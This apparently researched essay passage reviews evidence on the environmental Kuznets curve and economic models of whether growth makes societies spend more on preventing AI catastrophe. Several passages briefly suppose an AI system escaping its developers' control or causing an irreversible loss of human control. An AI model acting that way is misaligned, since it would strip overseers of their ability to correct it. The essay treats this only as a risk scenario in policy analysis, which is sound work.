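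They reproduced the original result exactly, with pollution peaking at an income of about $4,000. Then they ran the same regression on the corrected readings for the same cities and years. This time, pollution fell until income reached about $7,000, rose until about $14,000, and fell again.

Other reasonable changes gave other shapes:

- With pollution in logarithms, the peak was at about $3,000.
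- With extra variables for trade, investment and democracy, it was at $39,700, with a standard error of $49,300.
- Without the United States and Canada, pollution fell steadily as income rose.
- With only countries above $8,000 per person, it rose steadily.

Smoke kept an upside-down U, but the position and height of its peak varied widely. The sulphur dioxide curve was so uncertain that it could have been a steady rise, a steady fall, a U or an upside-down U. Harbaugh and colleagues concluded only that these data couldn't show whether growth harms or benefits the environment.

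One of their control variables, a ten-point democracy index, is relevant to the policy channel. In the regressions that included it, each extra point was associated with a sulphur dioxide reading about 3 units lower, against an average of 49. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense if citizens' wishes matter more where they can vote on them.

Stern's objections are statistical. Income and emissions both drift over time, and two drifting series can look related when they aren't. In one simulation he cites, researchers generated unrelated series and still found an apparent EKC in 40% of cases. Results also depend on which countries are in the sample. Stern and a co-author estimated that sulphur emissions peak at an income of $9,000 when they used only the rich countries of the OECD, and at more than $100,000 when they used countries with a much wider range of incomes.

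Stern compares growth rates instead of levels to reduce the problem of drift. In a country with average income, 1% more economic growth goes with about 0.85% more sulphur emissions. Apart from the effect of growth, emissions fall by about 1% a year, presumably because of better technology and regulation. At those rates, emissions would fall slightly in a country growing at 1% a year and rise by about 4% a year in one growing at 6%. Emissions can therefore fall in slow-growing rich countries even though growth still pushes them up, and in the totals alone this could be mistaken for an effect of wealth.

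Stern finds better support for the curve in the concentration of fine particles in the air, which is closer to what Grossman and Krueger first studied. But the turning point of about $7,000 has a standard error of more than $5,000, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. City air can also improve while national emissions rise, because industry and people spread out from crowded centres in the later stages of development.

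### Poor countries that cleaned up early

Stern noted in *The rise and fall of the environmental Kuznets curve* (2004) that developing countries sometimes adopt rich countries' standards after a short delay, and sometimes do better than some rich countries. He used this to dispute a strict reading of "grow first, then clean up", which implies that poor countries won't regulate until they are rich.

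Most rich countries had greatly reduced lead in petrol by the early 1990s, but so had many poorer ones. Lead levels varied much more among poor countries than among rich ones, which suggests that low income made a clean-up less certain without ruling it out.

Poor countries may have been able to move early because others had already paid to develop the technology. A country can adopt unleaded fuel and the engines that run on it even if it values clean air less than the country that developed them. The same could happen with AI safety methods that are cheap to copy. It is much less likely where safety means giving up a capability or delaying a release, since each country would have to make that sacrifice itself.

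### Newer evidence on carbon dioxide

Two recent papers defend the curve for carbon dioxide, the pollutant for which the early evidence was weakest.

Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2025) used data from 191 countries between 1989 and 2022 in *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. They found a turning point in carbon emissions at about $25,000 per person. The result held when they added control variables, weighted countries by population, switched data sources, dropped countries one at a time and split the period in two.

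They then asked whether climate policy changes the curve, measuring policy by the average price each country puts on its carbon emissions. Stricter policy made the curve lower and flatter, and carbon taxes had the strongest effect. At average income, 1% more GDP per person was associated with 1.41% more emissions, but only 1.07% where policy was one standard deviation stricter. A carbon tax of $6 a tonne was enough to put a country in the top quarter of those with such a tax, so even the stricter policies weren't necessarily very strict.

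This is good evidence against the complaint that the curve depends on a few countries or a particular choice of variables, but it doesn't address the other complaints. The data count emissions where they happen, so moving a factory abroad counts as a reduction at home. The paper's robustness checks don't include a test for the false relationships that can appear when data drift over time. Among the 39 advanced economies alone, where the fall should be clearest, the curve only flattened.

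The policy result also doesn't show that wealth creates demand. The effect of policy would be part of the effect of income if richer voters had asked for the carbon taxes, but not if the taxes came from stronger institutions or international commitments. Bettarelli and colleagues used each country's average policy over the whole period to limit the influence of income on policy, but that can't separate the two explanations, because rich countries might have had stricter policies throughout.

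Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman (2026) address the problem of drift in *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve*, a Tinbergen Institute paper. They studied 15 large economies from 1980 to 2019 and replaced the squared term with two S-shaped curves, one for the rise in emissions and one for the later fall. They also gave each country its own slowly changing trend, which can account for events such as France's switch to nuclear power. In their model, emissions peak at an income of about $38,000. When the model allows Europe to differ, the peak comes at about $30,000 there and $44,000 elsewhere.

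Adding the trends greatly improves the results of statistical tests on what the model leaves unexplained, which answers part of Stern's criticism. But this relies on an assumption about how much the trends can move. Trends that could move freely would absorb nearly everything, including the curve, so Amoroso and colleagues added a penalty to limit their movement. Without the penalty, the model fits the data more closely but gives implausible values for the curve. And the evidence for a downturn comes from the rich countries. For the seven emerging economies on their own, the peak lies just beyond the incomes they have reached.

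The main turning points are far apart, even allowing for the fact that the studies use dollars of different years:

| Source | Pollutant | Turning point per person |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and Krueger, first study | Sulphur dioxide in city air | $4,000–5,000 |
| Harbaugh and colleagues, all corrected data | Sulphur dioxide in city air | $20,081 |
| Stern | Fine particles in the air | $7,018 |
| Stern | Sulphur dioxide emissions | $101,000 |
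| Stern | Carbon dioxide emissions | $2.6 million |
| Bettarelli and colleagues | Carbon dioxide emissions | $25,000 |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Carbon dioxide emissions | about $38,000 |

Stern's figure of $2.6 million effectively means there is no turning point, while the two newer papers place one at incomes many countries could reach. The disagreement is mainly about whether emissions fell because of income or because of everything else that changed over the same years. Europe's earlier peak is hard to explain by income alone, and Amoroso and colleagues themselves point to its environmental rules and institutions.

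### Smoke, carbon dioxide and AI

The case for the curve is strongest for pollution that people can see and breathe. A city that cleans up its smoke soon gets most of the benefit itself, whereas a country that cuts its carbon dioxide shares the benefit with the whole world, and much of it arrives decades later. The difference lies in technology as well as demand. Factories could fit equipment that removed sulphur, but Stern notes that carbon dioxide had no comparable technology. Countries can still cut global pollutants, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows.

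Some AI risks, like smoke, mostly harm people in the country that fails to act. This is true when a hospital's diagnostic system misses tumours, or when criminals use cloned voices to rob pensioners. The victims can complain to their own government, so if richer citizens do demand more protection, that demand should appear first for risks like these.

AI-enabled cyberattacks are more like sulphur emissions, which do much of their damage at home but also drift over borders. The closest match to carbon dioxide is an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or one that helps somebody make a pandemic virus. Most of the potential victims live elsewhere, and the harm may come long after the decision that caused it. The AI risk is worse in one respect, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide as it builds up, while a catastrophe caused by AI might come with no such warning. AI also has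 no equivalent of a filter, since nobody yet has a reliable way to keep control of a system far more capable than people.

Stern recounts another objection, from Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who argued in 1995 that growing first and cleaning up later works only if pollution doesn't stop growth or do severe permanent harm along the way. Lead and smoke killed many people, but the countries that emitted them survived, grew richer and regulated them. If existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, however, a civilization could be destroyed while the risk is still rising and never reach the point where it falls.

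## Whether growth makes a society spend more on preventing catastrophe

Economists have built mathematical models in which a growing society chooses how much consumption to give up for a better chance of survival. They can't compare countries that acted early with countries that acted late, as researchers can with smoke pollution, because human extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to study it. Most of these models calculate what a society should do, given how much its people value consumption and survival, so they predict what it will do only if its government makes that choice.

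Jones published an early model of this kind in 2016. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how inventors in Jones's model can work on either ordinary or life-saving technology. As the society gets richer, it makes a "pivot to safety" and accepts slower growth. Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in 2020.

### When to stop using a dangerous AI

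Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. How long should a society keep using it? Let *u(c)* be the utility of a year with consumption *c*, and *u′(c)* the utility of one more dollar. The value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is

*v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)*

Another year of AI adds *g* to consumption but puts life itself at risk with probability *δ*, so the society should continue only while

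*v(c) ≤ g/δ*

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 by spreading a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million over 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Jones illustrates the rule with two made-up hazard rates. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and the hazard rate is 1%, *g/δ* is 10, so the society should use the AI until growth has raised *v* from 6 to 10. If the hazard rate is 2%, *g/δ* is 5, which is below *v*, so the society should never start.

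Growth makes this society more cautious, but how quickly depends on the curvature of utility (γ). With a hazard rate of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people have to become enormously richer before they value life at 10 years of consumption. When γ is 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption, so a modest gain in consumption is enough.

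In a second model, the society can take a one-off risk to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10%. It should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if γ is 2, and 1.9% if γ is 3. Even an AI that made consumption infinite would raise those limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. The limits rise so little because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, and Americans are already well on the way to it.

The limits are much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the society should accept an extinction risk of up to 29% if γ is 2, and 26.5% if γ is 3. Greater wealth would hardly reduce these limits. In Jones's formula, the limit falls only towards 25% as *v* rises, because people who value life more also want the extra years more. So even a very rich society could have good reason to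 take a large risk with AI if the AI would also cure its diseases.

Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse and would accept less risk.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In the later paper, which valued avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per American, Jones also considers how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

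In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones calculates that the society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies the uncertain numbers at random, the optimal spending averages above 8% of GDP and is at least 1% in most cases. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

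These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. On the model's assumptions, it would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000. The January and March 2025 versions of the paper appear to compare ten years of protection with one year of cost. With all ten years of cost included, spending wouldn't be worthwhile in the model until the risk reached about 2.4%.

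That is higher than the 1% in Jones's example but lower than many researchers' estimates. In a survey Jones cites, more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI venues gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI, depending on how the question was worded. So the case for spending at least 1% of GDP is strong for someone who accepts those estimates but weak for someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

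### How existential risk could rise and then fall

Jones's spending model covers a single decision. In a 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a civilization over centuries to see whether its existential risk would rise and then fall.

Let *A* be the most that the civilization could consume with its current technology, which improves by 2% a year. A planner chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the civilization consumes

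*C = A·x*

It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

*δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β*

where *δ̄* is a constant. A 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard rate by about α%, and a 1% cut in consumption lowers it by about β%. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. But if the civilization keeps its old level of consumption and puts all the growth into safety, *x* halves and the hazard rate halves too.

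The planner has to decide when giving up consumption becomes worthwhile. Giving up 1% of it costs utility in proportion to *C^(1−γ)*. The benefit is a hazard rate β% lower, which is worth more when the hazard rate is high and when the future has a high value, *V*. So the planner starts making sacrifices once

*β·δ·V > C^(1−γ)*

At first the civilization is poor and its technology isn't very dangerous, so the planner leaves *x* at 1 and the hazard rate rises by 2% a year. Growth then makes the future more valuable and extra consumption less valuable, until the two sides are equal. From then on, the planner lowers *x* just fast enough to keep them equal, and the hazard rate starts to fall.

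Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5, the rate at which the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The sacrifices begin around year 100, about 25 years from now. In the long run, the civilization changes at these rates:

| | Formula | Change per year |
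|---|---|---|
| Share of potential consumption kept, *x* | −g(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1) | −1.2% |
| Consumption, *C* | g(β−α)/(β+γ−1) | +0.8% |
| Hazard rate, *δ* | −g(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1) | −0.4% |

After a century at these rates, people consume more than twice as much as before, but they give up about 70% of what they could consume. Safety is a luxury good here, meaning that spending on it rises faster than income.

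The civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today. The risk of extinction in the 25 years before the peak is only about 3%. Nearly all of the danger comes after the peak, because the hazard rate then falls by just 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve.

This is very slow compared with AI development. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft online in 2019, a reader asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years, when people discussing AI risk mostly talked about 20 to 100. If the greatest danger from AI comes within the next 20 years, ordinary economic growth will have little time to change how much people are willing to sacrifice for safety.

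Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast. The planner waits 25 years to spend on safety because the model has no very cheap safety measures to start with, so it doesn't follow that nobody should spend on safety until then. If the first measures were cheap enough, the planner would begin at once, even while the hazard rate was still rising, and the long-run results would be the same.

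### Why survival depends on γ

A civilization can't survive indefinitely unless its hazard rate, the chance each year that a catastrophe ends it, keeps falling. At a constant 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. The rate also has to fall fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total.

Once the sacrifices have begun, the planner keeps *β·δ·V* equal to *C^(1−γ)*. What happens next depends on γ:

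- If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future stops growing. *C^(1−γ)* shrinks as consumption rises, and the hazard rate shrinks with it. Long-run survival is possible.
- If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows in step with *C^(1−γ)*. The hazard rate settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. That is too slow, and catastrophe is again certain.

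Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ above 1 partly because several macroeconomic studies support it. Estimates of how the VSL changes with income give less support. In the standard model, the VSL's income elasticity is always greater than γ. Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and values a year of life today at four years of consumption, which implies an elasticity of 1.75. That is well above the OECD's pooled estimate, and Masterman and Viscusi's estimates for richer countries were below 1. If those lower estimates and the standard model are both right, γ is below 1 in rich countries. Growth would still make people willing to pay more for safety, but not enough to save the civilization in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

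### Catastrophes that destroy income

Growth affects willingness to pay to prevent a catastrophe differently when the catastrophe would only make people poorer than when it would kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their work with that of the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who study catastrophes that take away a fixed proportion of consumption, or do equivalent harm. In those models, the share of income people would give up to avoid a catastrophe doesn't depend on how rich they are.

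Suppose γ is 2, so that utility is a constant minus 1/*C*, and there is a 10% chance of losing a fifth of consumption. To remove that risk, people would give up a share *w* of their consumption such that

*1/(1 − w) = 0.9 + 0.1 × (1/0.8)*

Consumption cancels out of the equation, so the answer is about 2.4% whether a person consumes $5,000 or $50,000 a year.

Extinction is different because it takes away everything, and the richer people are, the more utility they have to lose relative to the utility of one more dollar. The luxury argument therefore applies better to an AI that kills people than to one that crashes the financial system. A country that became ten times as rich might spend a much larger share of its income to prevent the deaths, but no larger a share to prevent the crash.

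### Whether safety can keep up with technology

According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considered the 2020 version of the existential risk Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". But Thorstad criticised that version because consumption drove the risk in it, and the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, a society that consumed less wouldn't necessarily be safer.

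Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that they believe the 2024 model is robust to this criticism. Technology now appears directly in the hazard rate, and it makes the world more dangerous unless the planner lowers *x*. That answers part of the objection. But because *x* is *C/A*, the same formula can also be written as

*δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β*

The model assumes that β is greater than α. This means a civilization that holds consumption constant and spends the whole gain from better technology on safety always lowers its hazard rate. Thorstad's doubt still applies to this assumption. Someone who thinks new technology will create dangers that no amount of money can contain would reject it, and AI that nobody knows how to control could be one of those dangers.

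Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption by pointing out that if it were false, catastrophe would be inevitable unless consumption fell to zero, so the speed of growth couldn't affect the chance of survival. That gives someone deciding how fast an economy should grow a good reason to focus on the case where safety can keep up, but it isn't evidence that safety will keep up.

### Whether faster growth is safer

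If wealth eventually makes a civilization safer, getting rich sooner might improve its chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner test this by modeling a sudden ten-year advance in technology today. The civilization then skips the next decade of risk, which would have totaled about 1.1%, and its chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

Skipping a decade helps only because the risk in this version comes from having dangerous technology. If the risk comes from developing it, a leap forward takes all the same risks at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. State hazard builds up each month the current model stays in use, while step hazard comes from moving to a stronger one. Slowing down therefore adds to state hazard but doesn't change step hazard, whereas stopping for good avoids all the later steps.

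In Gan's example, AI development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. A pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points, because developers would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause in month 15 would raise the risk by about 8 points, because the world would spend an extra year with a model that was already dangerous. These figures are based on assumed hazard rates, but they show that whether a delay helps can depend on when it starts.

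Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for the danger of developing technology by multiplying the hazard rate by *Ȧ^ζ*, where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology improves. If ζ is 1 and policy doesn't respond, the total risk depends on how far technology advances, not how fast. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when several happen at once, so faster growth raises the total risk.

A good planner would respond to faster growth with stricter safety measures. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration in growth lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 if β and γ are both 2. But this result assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments at no extra cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, whereas protective equipment that every laboratory needs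 does not.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that speeding up technology typically lowers existential risk, except when policy fails severely or the speed itself creates dangers. In the December 2025 version, they focus instead on which rate of growth would minimise the risk. They find that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk. They also criticise earlier models for assuming that a society which stopped developing technology would be perfectly safe.

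Faster growth can also add to the risk from development if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, according to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a review in the business newsletter 2PM. The safest rate of growth can then be finite, although it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

The paper is a case against stopping altogether, and it leaves open whether AI is now developing faster than the safest rate. 2PM nevertheless took it as a general case against slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had also warned in 2024 that theirs was not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes civilization safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

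A society can also choose which technologies to speed up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, so that progress in AI and progress in controlling it speed up together. In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Shifting some computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the modeled risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability.

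In Gan's model, safety research should shrink over time relative to customer use, the opposite of what happens in the growth models. Gan gives three reasons:

- The danger ends once the 18 months are over, so early safety research protects against more of it.
- Learning about safety depends on the share of computing power that goes to it, not the amount.
- Lost services count the same at every date, whereas in the growth models people mind losing consumption less as they get richer.

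In the growth models, people become more cautious only after they feel richer, and they may not feel richer during a burst of AI progress lasting a year or two.

### What happens without a good planner

In the main model, the planner responds perfectly to every new danger, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which policy doesn't respond at all. The hazard rate is *A·x*, and *x* falls as *(1 + t)^(−2)* however fast technology improves. If *A* grows as *(1 + t)^0.5*, the hazard rates of all future years add up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as *(1 + t)^1.5*, the total is infinite and the civilization is certain to be destroyed. A government that took ten years to pass any safety law, however quickly AI improved, would be closer to this example than to the perfect planner.

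Real governments are probably somewhere in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that policy is far from optimal. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this figure greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out spending that is also meant to prevent smaller disasters and the consumption that people lose to safety regulation.

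The planner also acts for the whole world, which was Shulman's objection to the early draft. Among competitors, extra resources can have the opposite effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the size of the market.

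Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's. In their model, a representative individual would devote substantial resources to preventing extinction and would sometimes choose not to develop AI powerful enough to transform the economy. They conclude that far too little work is being done on AI safety.

But *The Economics of p(doom)* also describes two ways the existential risk Kuznets curve could fail. One is a lack of coordination. The other is that AI systems take on fixed values that underrate the danger, because nobody has yet realised that growing consumption is raising the risk. People might then become rich enough to want much more safety after they had lost the power to choose it.

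### Rich and poor countries in the same year

These models don't show that a poorer country will be less careful with AI than a richer one in the same year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a poor civilization also has primitive technology, and it makes no sacrifices for safety partly because there is little danger to reduce. A poor country today faces today's AI, even though its income per person may be what America's was several generations ago.

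Jones argues that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing than richer people to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because an extra dollar is worth more to them. This follows if *v*, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, rises with income, which happens only if the income elasticity of the VSL is above 1.

Suppose consumption rises in step with income, and a poorer country has one-sixth of America's income. Jones's rule then gives the highest hazard rate that each country should accept in return for 10% growth:

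| | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 6 | 1.7% a year |
| Poorer country, elasticity 0.5 | 14.7 | 0.7% a year |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1 | 6 | 1.7% a year |
| Poorer country, elasticity 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.1% a year |

The OECD's estimates for poorer countries are all above 1, which gives Jones some support, but Masterman and Viscusi's figure of about 1 would imply that the two countries are equally cautious.

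The size of a country's economy may matter more than its income per person. In Jones's spending model, the risk depends on total spending, however many people share the cost. If people value safety in proportion to their income, a country of 600 million people should spend the same share of GDP as a country of 100 million people who are each six times as rich. A small country acting alone, even a very rich one, might not be able to buy enough safety to justify spending anything. This would give India more reason to pay for AI safety research than New Zealand has.

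In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who cares more about the future makes roughly the same choices as one whose civilization is richer. A patient government in a middle-income country might therefore accept stricter limits on AI than one in a rich country that plans only as far as the next election.

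## How external threat changes willingness to pay for safety

A country under threat might want more or less AI safety than a secure one, depending on what its people fear. People who fear a hazard will usually pay more for protection from it, as people in Taiwan seem to have been willing to do during the SARS epidemic. They may pay less if they fear something else, because that other danger could kill them anyway or because they want to save their money to protect themselves from it.

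A country would probably spend more on preventing AI accidents after suffering a serious one. Expecting a neighbour to invade, however, gives it a strong reason to spend money on soldiers and no new reason to fear AI accidents. The claim that insecure countries will neglect AI safety depends on how people respond to threats like invasion.

### When another danger could kill you anyway

Economists use "background risk" for a danger that someone faces in addition to the one they could pay to reduce. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, concluded that a background risk of death lowers the value of a statistical life (VSL), under reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes toward risk and toward leaving money to heirs. A large background risk can lower VSL substantially, but a small one makes almost no difference.

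The standard model of the VSL shows why. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of dying this year from a hazard they can pay to reduce, and a separate probability *q* of dying from something else, such as a war. The chance of surviving both is

*s = (1 − p)(1 − q)*

A tiny cut in *p* saves the person only if the war doesn't kill them, so it raises their chance of survival by only *(1 − q)* times the size of the cut. As before, *A* and *D* are the utility of wealth to a survivor and as a bequest, and *A′* and *D′* are the utility of one more dollar in each case. The VSL is then

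*VSL = (1 − q)(A − D) / (s·A′ + (1 − s)·D′)*

The war reduces the numerator because the protection is more likely to be wasted. It also reduces the denominator because the person is less likely to live to spend the money and so loses less by giving it up.

Suppose a dollar is worth half as much as a bequest as it is to a living person, and *p* is close to zero. The war then multiplies the VSL by

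*(1 − q) / (1 − q/2)*

This is always less than one because the protection loses value faster than the money, which would still benefit the heirs.

If money had no value after death, *D′* would be zero. The numerator and denominator would then both be multiplied by *1 − q*, so the factor would cancel and the war would not change the VSL.

A high level of the same hazard has the opposite effect. If *p* is large and *q* is zero, a cut in *p* still raises the chance of survival by its full amount, but the person is less likely to need the money. Economists call this the "dead-anyway" effect, since someone who will probably die anyway has little reason to save. The table compares the two effects:

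| Chance of dying this year | Change in VSL if the risk comes from another danger | Change in VSL if it comes from the same danger |
|---|---|---|
| *A dollar is worth half as much after death* | | |
| 1% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| 20% | −11% | +11% |
| 50% | −33% | +33% |
| *A dollar is worth nothing after death* | | |
| 1% | none | +1% |
| 20% | none | +25% |
| 50% | none | +100% |

Few threats are large enough for the background effect to matter over a single year. *Violent conflict and behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) studied 35 rural communities in Burundi, where civil war had killed more than 300,000 people. In the worst-hit community, attacks killed about 15% of the inhabitants over 11 years, or about 1.4% a year. That would lower the value of a statistical life (VSL) by only 0.7% if people valued money left as bequests half as much as money they have while alive.

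The effect may also disappear for the largest catastrophes. If a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would each kill a person's whole family, nobody would be left to inherit the money. In this model, fear of nuclear war would then give that person no reason to pay less for protection from AI.

A threat that lasts for decades matters more, because it shortens the life that the protection would save. Suppose someone could otherwise count on 40 more years, and a hostile neighbouring country adds one percentage point to their annual risk of death. Their remaining life expectancy falls to about 33 years. If the value of surviving is proportional to the years ahead, it falls by about 18%. With an income elasticity of 1, an 18% fall in income would have the same effect on the value of a statistical life. So even a severe and lasting threat might matter less than the difference in income between a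 rich country and a middle-income one.

### When a threat makes income uncertain

A war can also ruin people financially. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found that background financial risk lowers the VSL too, again substantially if the risk is large and negligibly if it is small.

Uncertainty about income lowers willingness to pay for safety in two ways. First, people who dislike risk get less utility, on average, from an uncertain income than from a steady one, so survival is worth slightly less to them. Second, they have more reason to hold on to their money. An extra dollar would be worth much more to them if they lost their savings and only a little less if they did well, so uncertainty raises its average value. Economists call this "prudence", and it is why people save in case of hard times.

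In the earlier hypothetical example, the utility of wealth is the logarithm of *w*/1,000, bequests are worth nothing, and a person with $100,000 has a VSL of about $460,000. Suppose the same person now has an even chance of ending up with $50,000 or $150,000. Average wealth is unchanged, but the VSL falls by 27%, to about $335,000, nearly all because an extra dollar is now worth more to the person. If the two outcomes were $90,000 and $110,000, the VSL would fall by only about 1%.

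Financial risk therefore seems more likely than the risk of death to reduce what threatened people will pay for safety. Even a war kills only a minority of people, while many more may worry about losing a home, a job or their savings. This also makes wealth and security harder to separate, because people in an insecure country can behave as if they were poorer, even if their average income is high.

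### Whether violence changes how people feel about risk

In these models, a threat changes people's circumstances but not their preferences. Living through violence might also change how willing people are to take risks. Researchers have tested this by offering gambles to people in several countries with recent or continuing conflicts.

In 2009, about six years after most of the fighting in Burundi ended, Voors and colleagues invited 300 heads of household there to take part in experiments. Some choices were between a sure amount and a 30% chance of winning 2,000 Burundian francs, then worth about $1.65. The money was real, and the average participant earned about five days' wages across all the experiments. People from communities where attacks had killed a larger share of the inhabitants took more risks to win money, but were no more or less willing to take risks to avoid losing it.

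People in violent places may already have differed from others before the war. Voors and colleagues checked for this and found that literacy, spending and several other characteristics didn't predict which households the army or the rebels attacked. This fits other accounts of the war, which describe the violence as largely indiscriminate. But they had no pre-war measure of the same people's willingness to gamble.

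The results from Afghanistan are harder to sum up as more or less caution. For *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014), Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues asked 2,027 people in December 2010 to take part in a hypothetical experiment. Of these, 1,127 agreed, and the main analysis covers the 816 who completed it without signs of confusion.

Participants compared gambles with 150 Afghanis for certain, about a day's wages, and with an even chance of 150 or 450. In standard theory, both comparisons should imply the same value for 150 Afghanis, but people valued the money much more when it was certain. The gap, which Callen and colleagues call the "certainty premium", was equivalent to an extra 37-percentage-point chance of winning 450.

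Before the gambles, the researchers asked a randomly chosen third of the participants to describe something that had frightened them in the past year. They also used military records to identify people whose local polling centre was within a kilometre of an attack. The attacks alone made no significant difference to the certainty premium. Recalling a frightening event also made little difference among people in places without attacks. But the premium was six points, or 16%, higher among people who had both lived near an attack and recalled a frightening event.

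The same frightened people were more willing to take risks when neither option was certain. Callen and colleagues concluded that violence may make people's decisions more sensitive to frightening memories without changing their underlying attitude to risk. Bombs that soldiers found before they exploded had no similar effect, which suggests that the attacks themselves mattered.

*The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2015) found that the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election made people much more cautious. The violence interrupted a survey of 5,049 young people. Interviewers had reached 1,180 of them before the crisis and spoke to the rest afterwards. Participants made hypothetical choices between lotteries with different amounts of risk.

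After the crisis, the share of people who always chose the safest lottery rose by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than 80%. The share who were neutral towards risk or enjoyed it fell by about a quarter. The survey team had randomly assigned people to an earlier or later round of interviews, and Jakiela and Ozier got similar results when they used that assignment to correct for differences between the people interviewed before and after the crisis.

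Fewer than 4% of these people said anyone in their household had been physically assaulted, although about three-quarters had been unable to go to market for basic necessities. So a conflict can make a whole population more cautious even when it injures few people.

The Turkish evidence has the strongest design, because a lottery decided where conscripts served. *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences* (Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,024 men who did their military service between 1984 and 2011. About a quarter had gone to the conflict zone in the south-east, where the army was fighting Kurdish separatists. A random half of the men chose between sure amounts of money and an even chance of 2,500 lira, slightly more than a month's minimum wage. The researchers paid two of these men.

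Men who had served in the conflict zone were 4.6 percentage points less likely to be risk-averse and 5.5 points more likely to enjoy risk. They also felt more in control of their lives, which Kıbrıs and colleagues suggest may explain the change.

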